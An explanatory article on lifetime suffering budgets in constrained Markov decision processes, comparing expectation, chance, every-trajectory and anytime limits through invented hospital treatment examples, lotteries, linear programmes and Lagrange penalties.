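# Lifetime suffering budgets in sequential decision-making: tracking accumulated suffering, randomised policies, and what a budget guarantees

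## What a lifetime suffering budget is, and how sequential decisions are modelled

A lifetime suffering budget is an upper limit on the total suffering that any one individual may undergo while a decision-maker pursues some other good. For example, a hospital might use software to schedule treatment for a chronic illness. Every month the software assigns each patient an intensive or a gentle course, aiming to produce as much health as possible overall. Intensive courses treat the illness more effectively but hurt more, so the schedule that produces the most health may give the same patient one intensive course after another. To prevent this, the hospital sets a budget B, and no patient's total suffering over the whole period of care may exceed it. Employers face the same problem when they distribute burdensome work, such as night shifts or the clean-up of a contaminated building.

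Radiation protection already uses a lifetime limit of this kind. eCFR's *Planned special exposures*, a section of the online edition of United States federal regulations, lets a licence-holder give an adult worker an extra radiation dose in exceptional situations. Under the text of July 2026, the licence-holder must first find out the worker's lifetime doses. The extra exposures, together with any earlier doses above the normal limits, may not exceed the annual limit in any year, or five times the annual limit over the worker's life. The main annual limit in eCFR is 5 rems, so the lifetime allowance is 25 rems, and every dose above the annual limits is subtracted from that allowance, even one from an accident. The allowance covers only exceptional doses, not all the radiation of a working life, and a radiation dose is not suffering. But a suffering budget needs the same bookkeeping, with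 one account per person that the decision-maker must check before acting.

The mathematics comes from the study of constrained Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker maximises a reward subject to limits on some accumulated quantity, which the technical literature calls "cost" or "damage". In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) use a vehicle's fuel consumption as their first example, with the tank's capacity as the budget, though they also name medicine as a field of application. Treating this quantity as a person's suffering is an interpretation. The theorems hold for any quantity that adds up in the required way, but they do not show that suffering does.

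### A momentary floor and a lifetime budget

A momentary floor is the rule that no moment of a person's life may be worse than some level. Stated in terms of suffering, it puts a cap m on each single period, while a lifetime budget puts a cap B on the sum. If $c_t$ is the suffering of one person in period t, and there are H periods, the two rules are

$$c_t \le m \ \text{ for every } t \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_H \le B.$$

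Suppose that monthly suffering runs from 0 to 10, with a monthly cap of m = 6 and a lifetime budget of B = 40. A patient who lives for twenty months with pain at 3 stays well below the monthly cap but accumulates 60, which exceeds the budget. A patient who spends one month at 9 and suffers nothing before or after exceeds the cap, but has a total of only 9. Over H months, a patient can break either rule without breaking the other whenever B lies between m and H times m. If B is larger than that, nobody who keeps to the monthly cap can exceed the budget. If B is below m, any month that exceeds the cap also breaks the budget, provided that suffering is never negative.

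A decision-maker may want both rules, but they differ greatly in what they require. A hospital can enforce a momentary floor with a fixed list of permitted treatments for each condition a patient may be in. The list excludes any treatment that could hurt more than m or could lead to a condition with no permitted treatments. The hospital doesn't need to know what the patient has already been through. But the list doesn't limit the patient's total suffering, and McMahan and Zhu include limits on single steps among the approaches whose solutions can exceed a limit on accumulated cost by any amount.

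### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of decisions that follow one another under uncertainty. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact definition for the case with a fixed end. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states, which describe the situation at a given time;
- a set of actions;
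- transition probabilities $P_t(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is s′ if the decision-maker takes action a in state s at time t;
- a reward $r_t(s, a)$ for each step;
- a horizon H, the number of steps.

The model is named after the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, further information about the past does not change the probabilities of what comes next.

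In a small version of the hospital case, a patient is either in a flare or stable, and in each of three months the hospital chooses an intensive or a gentle course of treatment. The numbers below are invented and stay the same from month to month. During a flare, the intensive course gives slightly less health that month than the gentle one, because the patient spends much of it in bed, but it makes the patient more likely to be stable afterwards.

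| State | Course | Reward (health this month) | Chance of being stable next month | Suffering this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | Intensive | 3 | 80% | 5 |
| Flare | Gentle | 4 | 30% | 1 |
| Stable | Intensive | 7 | 90% | 5 |
| Stable | Gentle | 9 | 90% | 1 |

The last column extends the ordinary MDP. With several patients, the model has one such column for each, containing the suffering cost $c_t^i$ for person i at time t. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP in a similar way by giving each person affected by the decisions a separate reward function.

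A trajectory is one complete course of events: the states, actions, rewards and suffering that actually occur from the first month to the last. The history at time t is the part of the trajectory that has already happened, including the state the patient is in now. From the history one can compute a person's running total, which McMahan and Zhu define as the cost up to but not including the current step:

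$$C_t^i = c_1^i + c_2^i + \dots + c_{t-1}^i.$$

The remaining budget is $z_t^i = B - C_t^i$. A patient who has had one intensive and one gentle course enters the third month with a running total of 6. That patient has 2 left under a budget of 8.

### Policies

A policy is a rule that specifies what the decision-maker does in every situation that may arise. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) classifies policies by the information they use and by whether they involve chance. A memoryless (or "Markov") policy uses only the current state and the time, whereas a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. A deterministic policy selects a single action, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability and one is drawn at random. These two independent distinctions give four classes of policy, which *Mean-Variance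 Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines for problems with a fixed end.

| | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Give the intensive course in every flare | In every flare, toss a coin between the two courses |
| History-dependent | Give the intensive course in a flare, unless the patient has already had one | In a flare, draw lots, with lower odds of the intensive course for a patient who has already had one |

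The classes overlap. A deterministic policy is a randomised one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and a memoryless policy is a history-dependent one that ignores past states and actions. Other policies use only part of the history. For example, *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines policies that depend only on the current state and the reward accumulated so far.

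Letting a policy depend on history greatly increases the number of possible policies. In the three-month example, a single patient is in one of two states each month, and two courses are available. A memoryless deterministic policy therefore specifies six choices, one for each state in each month, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such policies. A history-dependent policy specifies a choice for each possible history: 2 in the first month, 8 in the second and 32 in the third. These 42 choices give 2⁴² deterministic policies, more than four trillion.

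Fixing a policy and a starting state gives every trajectory a definite probability. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward, which is the sum of all trajectories' total rewards, each weighted by its trajectory's probability.

### Why an MDP without a budget needs neither memory nor lotteries

With no constraint on the total, the four trillion policies are superfluous. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and memoryless. The classical way to find one is backward induction, which starts at the last step and works towards the first. It rests on a principle due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) puts at the centre of its treatment: whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state in which they left the decision-maker. Write $V_t(s)$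 for the most reward that one can expect from time t onwards in state s. Nothing is left to gain after the end, so $V_{H+1}(s) = 0$, and for every earlier time

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

In the last month of the example only the immediate reward counts. The gentle course is best in both states, and the values are 4 for a flare and 9 for a stable month. One step back, in the second month, a patient in a flare can expect

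- 3 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 11 with the intensive course;
- 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 9.5 with the gentle one.

The hospital should choose the intensive course, and a lottery cannot improve on this. If the patient gets the intensive course with probability p, the expected reward is 11p + 9.5(1 − p), which is never more than 11. Feinstein and colleagues explain that, in general, the value of a randomised action is a weighted average of the values of the single actions, so it cannot exceed the best of them. When two actions tie, a lottery between them has the same value as either one.

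Remembering the patient's history cannot increase the reward, for a related reason. The rewards, the transition probabilities and the values 4 and 9 computed in the previous step are the same for every history that ends in a flare this month, so the comparison of 11 with 9.5 has the same result whatever happened earlier. A policy that treats two patients in this state differently because of their histories could therefore treat them the same without losing reward. The same argument applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

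The policy still has to depend on the month. During a flare, the intensive course is right in the second month but wrong in the third, because no later month remains for the patient to benefit. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that policies generally depend on time when the horizon is finite. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the policy no longer needs to depend on the month.

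RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, reaches the result for the endless case differently. For any policy, with or without memory, and any given start, there is a memoryless policy that takes each action in each state as often as the original, in the discounted average. Expected reward depends only on these frequencies, so it is the same for both policies. But the argument covers only averages, and two policies with identical frequencies can distribute suffering differently over individual trajectories. One might spread painful courses evenly across patients, while the other concentrates them on a few unlucky ones.

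### What "non-Markovian" means

Suppose the hospital sets a budget of 8 for the three months. Two patients are in a flare at the start of the second month. One was in a flare from the beginning, had an intensive course and has a running total of 5. The other was stable, had a gentle course and has a running total of 1. The model treats them as being in the same state at the same time, so backward induction recommends the intensive course for both. The patient with a total of 1 can have it, because the total rises to 6 and a gentle third month brings it to 7. The same course would raise the other patient's total from 5 to 10, so the hospital must refuse it. But the entry "flare, month two" doesn't distinguish the two patients, because it leaves out the running total.

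In this sense a lifetime budget is non-Markovian, because whether it permits an action depends on something that the current state does not record. The illness itself is still Markovian, since the probabilities of how it develops depend only on the patient's present condition and the treatment. The difficulty also depends on what the hospital records, since a chart that listed the running total would let it tell the two patients apart.

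Alamdari and colleagues use the word in the same way for fairness over time. In one of their examples, two countries share 80,000 doses of vaccine. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 a month for two months, and then country B does the same. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so the final totals don't show that country B had to wait under the first. In another example, three children share 24 doughnuts and eat each one as soon as they get it. The state then doesn't show how many each child has had, so we need the history to judge whether the distribution was fair. Past pain can be missing from the state in the same way, when a patient's present condition doesn't show what earlier courses of treatment felt like.

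Problems that don't involve suffering or fairness can also require memory. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) studies a decision-maker who cares about a probability concerning the total reward, rather than the average total reward. The optimal policy has to track a threshold minus the reward received so far, which has the same form as a remaining budget. Searching only memoryless deterministic policies is therefore not enough, although a deterministic policy with memory suffices.

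A budget does not always make memory necessary and lotteries unnecessary. In the three-month example, one further step of backward induction gives 19.2 for the intensive course and 16.95 for the gentle one in a first-month flare, so the policy that maximises health starts a patient in a flare on an intensive course. With probability 80% the patient is then stable, has two gentle months and ends with a total suffering of 7. With probability 20% the flare persists, a second intensive course follows, and the total reaches 11. The average is 7.8, just inside the budget of 8, but one in five of these patients ends well above it. Whether the policy is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies to the average or to each patient's actual total. The same choice determines whether meeting a budget requires memory, lotteries or both.

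## Four meanings of staying within a budget

Write $C = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_H$ for one person's total suffering over the whole period. The total varies from one trajectory to another, so a limit on it can take four forms:

- An expectation budget requires the probability-weighted average of the total to be at most B: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le B$.
- A chance limit requires the probability of exceeding B to be at most a stated number δ: $\mathbb{P}(C > B) \le \delta$.
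- An every-trajectory budget requires the total to be at most B with probability one: $\mathbb{P}(C \le B) = 1$.
- An anytime budget requires the same of the running total after each period: $\mathbb{P}(c_1 + \dots + c_t \le B \ \text{for every } t) = 1$.

In the three-month example, the policy that produces the most health gives patients who start in a flare an average accumulated suffering of 7.8, so it meets an expectation budget of 8. One in five of these patients exceeds 8, so the policy also meets a chance limit of 20% or more. It breaks the other two budgets.

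McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, writes the every-trajectory budget as a requirement that the maximum suffering over all trajectories possible under the policy stay within B. A trajectory that exceeds B therefore rules out the policy even if its chance of occurring is one in a million. The formula for the chance limit follows Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, except that they discount later periods, while the totals here count every period equally.

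Terminology varies between papers. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) call the every-trajectory budget a "worst-case" constraint, while many others call it "almost sure". In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) use "anytime" for a learning algorithm that returns a safe policy whenever someone stops it, which is unrelated to running totals. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their learning algorithm is safe "with high probability", where "safe" means that the expected cost of each episode stays within the limit. The probability concerns what the algorithm has learned about the system it controls. A single episode may still exceed the limit, so this is an expectation budget, not a chance limit.

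### A two-period example

A smaller example, again with invented numbers, separates the conditions more clearly. The suffering budget is 8. In period 1, a patient suffers either 0 or 6, each with probability 1/2, whatever the hospital does. The patient then recovers to the same visible state either way. In period 2, the hospital chooses between a strong treatment, with a benefit of 10 and suffering of 8, and a mild one, with a benefit of 4 and suffering of 2.

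| Policy in period 2 | Possible totals | Mean total | Mean benefit | Chance of exceeding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always mild | 2 or 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Always strong | 8 or 14 | 11 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Coin flip between the two | 2, 8, 8 or 14 | 8 | 7 | 1/4 |
| Strong only if period 1 was painless | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The coin flip gives four equally likely totals, one for each combination of a painless or painful first period with a mild or strong treatment.

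The last two policies have the same mean total and the same mean benefit. Both meet the expectation budget, but the coin flip gives one patient in four a total of 14, while the last policy gives every patient a total of exactly 8. Only the last policy guarantees each patient that the total will not exceed 8. To follow it, the hospital must remember what happened in period 1.

A perverse policy that gives the strong treatment only to patients whose first period was painful has the same mean suffering and mean benefit. Half of all patients then end with total suffering of 2 and half with 14, for a mean of 8, and the mean benefit is 7. Under any policy, mean total suffering equals the mean benefit plus 1, because each treatment causes 2 less suffering than it gives benefit and period 1 adds 3 on average. An expectation budget of 8 therefore caps the mean benefit at 7 but leaves open how suffering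 is distributed among patients.

Castellano, Min and colleagues simulated a similar contrast in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021). At each step of their example, a controller can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. Under an every-trajectory budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. They compared it with a policy that meets an expectation budget of 5 by going left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average damage and reward are also 5, but they found its damage "highly variable". An episode's damage exceeds 5 whenever the controller goes left six times in a row, which has probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. In their model, a single step causes at most one unit of damage. McMahan and Zhu later treated damage of any size.

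### Which condition implies which

An anytime budget implies an every-trajectory budget, because the running total must be within B at every moment, including the end. An every-trajectory budget implies every chance limit with the same B, however small δ is. It also implies the expectation budget, since an average of numbers that never exceed B cannot exceed B. Jiang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for policies that satisfy their worst-case constraint.

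The coin flip shows that a policy can meet an expectation budget without meeting an every-trajectory budget. It also fails any chance limit below 25%. A policy can likewise meet a chance limit without meeting an expectation budget. Always choosing the strong treatment meets a limit of 50%, but its mean total is 11. With a limit of 10%, the hospital could give the strong treatment to everyone whose first period was painless and to one in five of the others, chosen at random. One patient in ten would then end with a total of 14. The mean benefit would be 7.6 and the mean total 8.6, which is still above the expectation budget.

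A chance limit with δ = 0 is an every-trajectory budget. If suffering is never negative, an expectation budget of zero is also an every-trajectory budget of zero, because a non-negative quantity can average zero only if it is zero with probability one.

A chance limit does not depend on how far a total exceeds B. McMahan and Zhu point out that once a trajectory has exceeded the budget, more suffering adds nothing to the violation, so the limit gives no reason to prevent it. Suppose that a painful first period meant suffering of 9 instead of 6. Half of all patients would then exceed the budget of 8 whatever the hospital did next. A chance limit of 50% would no longer protect these patients, and the best policy would be to give them the strong treatment as well, which would take them to 17 instead of 11.

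Jiang and colleagues also study a condition that limits the mean excess, $\mathbb{E}[(C - B)^+] \le \beta$, where $(C-B)^+$ is the amount by which the total exceeds B, or zero if it doesn't. In the original example with B = 8, the mean excess is 1.5 for the coin flip and 3 for the policy that always chooses the strong treatment. This condition gives the hospital a reason to spare someone already over the budget further suffering. But because it limits only an average, any β above zero permits a large excess if the excess is rare enough.

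### When relief refunds the budget

The every-trajectory budget and the anytime budget are equivalent if no step can reduce the accumulated suffering. The running total then never falls, so if the final total is within B, every earlier total was too. Castellano and colleagues rely on this when they replace a cap on total damage with a check at each step. In their model damage is never negative, so later steps cannot undo a violation.

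The every-trajectory and anytime budgets differ if a period can count as negative suffering. In McMahan and Zhu's vehicle example, refuelling is a negative cost because it restores part of the fuel budget. For a patient, a period of relief would similarly subtract from the suffering already counted. Suppose that under a budget of 8, a patient suffers 10 in the first period and then has relief worth 4. The final total of 6 satisfies the every-trajectory budget, but the hospital broke the anytime budget when the running total reached 10. The anytime budget is the right one for fuel because a car cannot drive on fuel it has not yet taken on. For a person, the choice depends on whether later relief can make up for earlier pain.

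Jiang and colleagues make the common simplifying assumption that costs are never negative. They call it harmless because one can add a fixed amount to every period's cost and raise the budget to match. This works for their conditions, which all concern the final total over a fixed number of periods, but it fails for an anytime budget. In the example with relief, adding 4 to each of the two periods changes the costs from 10 and −4 to 14 and 0, and the budget from 8 to 16. The running total is then 14 after each period, which is within 16, so the first period no longer violates the budget. The violation would remain if the budget instead rose by 4 per period, to 12 after the first and 16 after the second.

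In the treatment example, suffering is never negative, so its every-trajectory results hold for the anytime budget as well.

### What the stricter promise costs

With a budget of 8, the every-trajectory budget costs nothing in the treatment example, since both it and the expectation budget allow a benefit of 7. With a budget of 10, they come apart. Under the expectation budget, the hospital can give the strong treatment with probability 5/6. The mean total is then

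$$3 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 2 = 10,$$

and the mean benefit is 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 4 = 9. Under the every-trajectory budget, a patient with a painful first period still cannot have the strong treatment, because 6 + 8 = 14. The best policy is the same as before, with a total of 8 for everyone and a benefit of 7. Each patient has 2 units of budget left over, but no treatment fits into them.

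| Budget | Most benefit under an expectation budget | Most benefit under an every-trajectory budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | no policy keeps it |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 11 | 10 | 7 |
| 14 | 10 | 10 |

The every-trajectory budget can never allow more benefit than the expectation budget with the same B, because every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. As the expectation budget grows from 5 to 11, the best attainable benefit rises steadily. Under the every-trajectory budget, the benefit stays at 7 until B reaches 14, then jumps to 10. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best attainable reward can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the budget or the costs. For example, if a treatment causes suffering of exactly B, even a tiny cut in the budget rules it out. A hospital that sets an every-trajectory budget should therefore check what a slightly higher or lower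 limit would do, especially if it measures suffering only roughly.

The additional 2 units of benefit under the expectation budget of 10 come entirely from taking some patients over the limit. To reach a mean benefit of 9, the hospital must give the strong treatment to five patients in six. Only half of all patients had a painless first period, so at least one patient in three must have the strong treatment after a painful first period and end with an accumulated suffering of 14.

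McMahan and Zhu show that tightening the simpler expectation budget until no patient exceeds the real limit can sacrifice an arbitrarily large part of the reward. In the treatment example with a limit of 8, a hospital that doesn't remember period 1 can rule out a total of 14 only by never using the strong treatment. It would have to lower the expectation budget to 5, and the benefit would fall to 4, compared with 7 under the policy with memory.

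### What an average guarantees about one life

An expectation budget does guarantee something about an individual's total, provided that suffering is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a total with a mean of at most B reaches k times B with probability at most 1/k:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge kB) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

This bound holds because trajectories with a total of at least kB contribute at least $kB \times \mathbb{P}(C \ge kB)$ to the mean, and the others contribute at least zero. The mean is at most B, so $kB \times \mathbb{P}(C \ge kB) \le B$, and dividing by kB gives $\mathbb{P}(C \ge kB) \le 1/k$. Under an expectation budget of 8, the chance of a total of 16 or more is at most a half, and the chance of 80 or more is at most one in ten.

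For k = 1 the inequality only limits the probability to 1, so an expectation budget alone gives no useful limit on the chance of reaching B itself. For larger k the true probability is often well below the bound. In Castellano and colleagues' example, the policy with a mean of 5 reaches 10 or more with probability (5/6)¹⁰, about 16%, while the bound is 50%. But no better bound holds in general, because a total that equals kB with probability 1/k and is otherwise zero has a mean of exactly B. For example, a treatment that causes suffering of 100B in one patient in a hundred and none in the rest meets the expectation budget, even if a painless alternative exists. If relief can make totals negative, the guarantee no longer holds. Totals of 100 and −84 with equal probability, for instance, have a mean of 8.

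One can also use the inequality in reverse to get a chance limit from an expectation budget. If the mean total is at most δ times B, the probability of reaching B is at most δ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version of this for dangerous states, in which the expected number of visits to such states is an upper bound on the probability of ever entering one. The method is safe but stricter than necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on an expected total can imply a limit on a probability without being equivalent to it. In the treatment example, this method would require a mean of at most 2 to guarantee a chance limit of 25% on exceeding 8. No policy has a mean below 5, so the method rules out every policy, including the coin flip, which meets the chance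 limit with a mean of 8.

The guarantee also covers only the total expected at the start. Under the coin flip, a patient's expected total before period 1 is 8. After a painful first period, the same patient's expected total is 6 + 5 = 11, with an even chance of 14. The hospital has still kept its expectation budget, because patients with a painless first period now have an expected total of only 5. McMahan and Zhu object to expectation budgets because the overall average doesn't reassure someone facing the harm.

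Treating more patients doesn't reduce the share who end with a total of 14. If 1,000 patients go through the coin-flip policy independently, their average total will be close to 8, and about 250 of them will end with 14. With 100,000 patients, the average will be even closer to 8, but about a quarter will still end with 14. The hospital's yearly figures would show it keeping to its budget almost exactly.

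A budget for the average across patients is weaker still. The hospital could choose 100 of the 1,000 patients in advance, impose suffering of 80 on each and spare the other 900, and the average would be 8. Markov's inequality, applied to shares of patients instead of probabilities, shows that no more than 100 patients can reach 80 while the average stays at 8. The budget therefore limits how many patients suffer that much but protects no particular patient. A separate expectation budget for each patient would forbid this plan, because the chosen patients would each have an expected total of 80. But it would allow the hospital to draw the 100 patients by lot, because each patient would have a one-in-ten chance of 80 before the draw, and so an expected total of 8, which is within the individual budget.

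## Budgets met on average: why the best policy may be a lottery

Suppose a hospital treats each patient once, with either the strong treatment (benefit 10, suffering 8) or the mild one (benefit 4, suffering 2), under an expectation budget of 5. Always giving the strong treatment breaks the budget, so a hospital that treats every patient alike can only give the mild one, for a benefit of 4. If it tosses a fair coin for each patient instead, mean suffering is exactly 5 and the mean benefit rises to 7.

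Without a budget, a lottery cannot beat the best single action. But an expectation budget may exclude that action while allowing a lottery that includes it. Here the mild treatment leaves 3 units of the budget unused, and only a lottery can use them.

### The linear programme

With several periods, the chance that a patient reaches a given state depends on earlier choices, so the hospital cannot work out the right lottery for each state separately. The usual method treats the probabilities of states and actions as the unknowns. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the patient is in state s at time t and receives treatment a. Together these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state s, they must satisfy the flow equations

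$$\sum_a x_1(s,a) = \mu(s), \qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, x_t(s,a).$$

The second equation means that the probability of being in s′ at time t + 1 equals the probability that flows into s′ from all states and treatments at time t. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations come from a policy, which chooses treatment a in state s at time t with probability

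$$q_t(a \mid s) = \frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x_t(s,a')}.$$

In states that the patient never reaches, the policy can do anything. The best policy under K expectation budgets then solves

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \ \sum_{t,s,a} r_t(s,a)\, x_t(s,a) \quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad \sum_{t,s,a} c_t^i(s,a)\, x_t(s,a) \le B^i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, K.$$

The objective and all the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, and known algorithms solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. This linearity depends on the choice of unknowns. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) limits the probability of each state in each period and uses the action probabilities as unknowns. Its constraints are not convex, because the probability of being in a state depends on a product of matrices,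 one for each earlier step. The same limits are linear in the occupancy measure.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) uses a linear programme of this kind to design trials that assign each new participant to a treatment based on earlier results. The programme maximises the expected number of successful treatments, with limits on quantities such as the probability of declaring a difference between two equally good treatments.

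The three-month example with flares is small enough to solve by hand. The gentle course is better for both health and suffering in every stable month and in the last month, so the hospital has only two choices to make for a patient who starts in a flare. It must choose a course for month 1, and a course for month 2 if the patient is in a flare then.

| Flare in month 1 | Flare in month 2 | Mean total suffering | Mean total health |
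|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Gentle | 3 | 15.9 |
| Gentle | Intensive | 5.8 | 16.95 |
| Intensive | Gentle | 7 | 18.9 |
| Intensive | Intensive | 7.8 | 19.2 |

Under an expectation budget of 5, a hospital that can't use lotteries must use the gentle course throughout. Solving the linear programme gives a better policy, which is to choose the course in month 1 by tossing a fair coin and to use the gentle course from then on. The best lottery depends on the budget.

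| Budget | Most health without a lottery | Most health with a lottery | Where the lottery takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9 | 17.4 | Month 1, intensive course with probability 1/2 |
| 6 | 16.95 | 18.15 | Month 1, intensive course with probability 3/4 |
| 7 | 18.9 | 18.9 | None needed |
| 7.4 | 18.9 | 19.05 | Flare in month 2, intensive course with probability 1/2 |
| 7.8 | 19.2 | 19.2 | None needed |

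With a budget of 6, a hospital that doesn't use lotteries would save the intensive course for patients who are still in a flare in month 2. No optimal lottery includes that plan at any budget, because a lottery between the plans with means of 3 and 7 gives more health for the same mean suffering.

### How many lotteries a budget needs

In every row of the table, the hospital needs a lottery in at most one state and month. In general, a policy with K budgets needs at most K extra actions in total, where an extra action is any action beyond the first that the policy uses in a given state at a given time. A lottery between two treatments counts as one extra action, and a lottery among three counts as two.

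The proof works by counting unknowns. Adding an unknown for the unused part of each budget turns that budget into an equation. The occupancy measures that satisfy all the conditions form a bounded set with flat sides, so if any policy meets the budgets, the programme has an optimal solution at a corner of this set. Such a corner is a "basic solution", meaning that the columns of coefficients of the positive unknowns are linearly independent, so the positive unknowns cannot outnumber the equations in which they appear.

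Let N be the number of combinations of state and time that the patient reaches with positive probability. In the flow equation of a combination that the patient never reaches, every positive unknown has a coefficient of zero, so we can drop that equation. This leaves N flow equations and K budget equations, and therefore at most N + K positive unknowns. Each of the N combinations needs at least one action, so at most K positive unknowns remain for extra actions and unused amounts of budget. A budget that the policy does not use up takes one of these K places and therefore does not require a lottery.

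In the three-month example with a budget of 5, the patient reaches five combinations of month and state: a flare in month 1, and either state in months 2 and 3. The optimal solution has six positive unknowns, one for each combination and one more for the second course in the month-1 lottery.

Baas and colleagues state the same bound for their trials. They recast their problem as a discounted one with an infinite horizon, then derive the bound from two theorems in Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They welcome the lotteries because trial designers usually want random assignment. In earlier designs based on MDPs, the designer had to impose randomisation.

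With no budgets, K is zero, so every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for long-run averages, along with the converse that every deterministic policy gives a corner. The proof assumes that each policy has only one set of states in which the process can remain for ever. Adding a single budget cuts the shape with these corners along a plane. The new corners lie where the plane crosses an edge between two deterministic policies, which is why the best policy mixes two of them.

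A lottery can be necessary even without a budget. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, study a decision-maker who maximises the average of only the highest rewards. They find problems in which no policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal, and they prove that a lottery between two actions is always enough.

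### A price on suffering

Another way to handle a budget is to maximise benefit minus λ times suffering, where the penalty λ is the budget's Lagrange multiplier. For a given λ, this is an ordinary MDP, which backward induction can solve. In the one-treatment example, the strong treatment scores 10 − 8λ and the mild one 4 − 2λ. The strong treatment scores higher when λ is below 1, and the mild one when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 both score 2, and so does every lottery between them.

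No fixed penalty per unit of suffering therefore selects the fair coin. A penalty below 1 leads to mean suffering of 8, and a penalty above 1 leads to a benefit of only 4. At 1, giving everyone the strong treatment scores as well as flipping the coin, so the penalty doesn't determine how often the hospital should use each treatment.

The price still gives the correct value of the problem. If the hospital earns back λ for each of the 5 units in its budget, its best score is

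$$L(\lambda) = \max(10 - 8\lambda,\ 4 - 2\lambda) + 5\lambda = \max(10 - 3\lambda,\ 4 + 3\lambda).$$

The lowest value of L is 7, at λ = 1, which matches the benefit of the best lottery. Baas and colleagues prove that the lowest value of L and the best lottery's benefit are equal in their constrained problem. This value of λ also measures how much benefit a slightly larger budget adds. In the three-month example, each extra unit of budget adds 0.75 units of health between budgets of 3 and 7, a rate of 0.375 between 7 and 7.8, and nothing above 7.8.

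For large trials, Baas and colleagues use repeated backward induction to search for the best penalty weight for each budget, which takes less computation than solving the full linear programme. If the policy found with those weights uses up every budget whose weight is positive, it is optimal. Otherwise, their method returns a policy that meets the constraints but may be suboptimal, along with an upper bound on how far it falls short of the optimum.

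Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the difficulty also arises in a simple task where a robot moves between a central room and two outer rooms. From the centre it must go to one of the outer rooms, and from an outer room it can either stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each outer room and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step is optimal. Suppose instead that the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in the centre and a fixed reward for each step in an outer room. If one outer room's reward is more than 1 and more than the other's, the robot stays there for ever. If both rewards are less than 1, it spends half its time in the centre and too little in at least one outer room. If both are exactly 1, all policies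 earn the same reward.

Ties of this kind are unavoidable when only a lottery is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem also gets the highest score at the right penalty per unit of suffering. With that penalty fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy also gets the highest score and ties with the lottery.

### Letting the price change

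The solution of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is to keep changing the price while the policy runs, and to include the current price in the state. The price rises after a period that misses the requirement and falls after one that does better than required. Suppose that a hospital chooses between the strong and the mild treatment every month, with an average allowance of 5 units of suffering per month. Under their rule, the price after month k is

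$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - 5)\big),$$

where $c_k$ is the suffering in month k and η sets the speed of adjustment. Take η = 0.1 and a starting price of 0. The strong treatment raises the price by 0.3 and the mild one lowers it by 0.3. The hospital gives the strong treatment in each of the first four months, until the price reaches 1.2. It then gives the mild treatment, the price falls to 0.9, and from then on the two treatments alternate. Average suffering approaches 5 and the average benefit approaches 7, without any coin.

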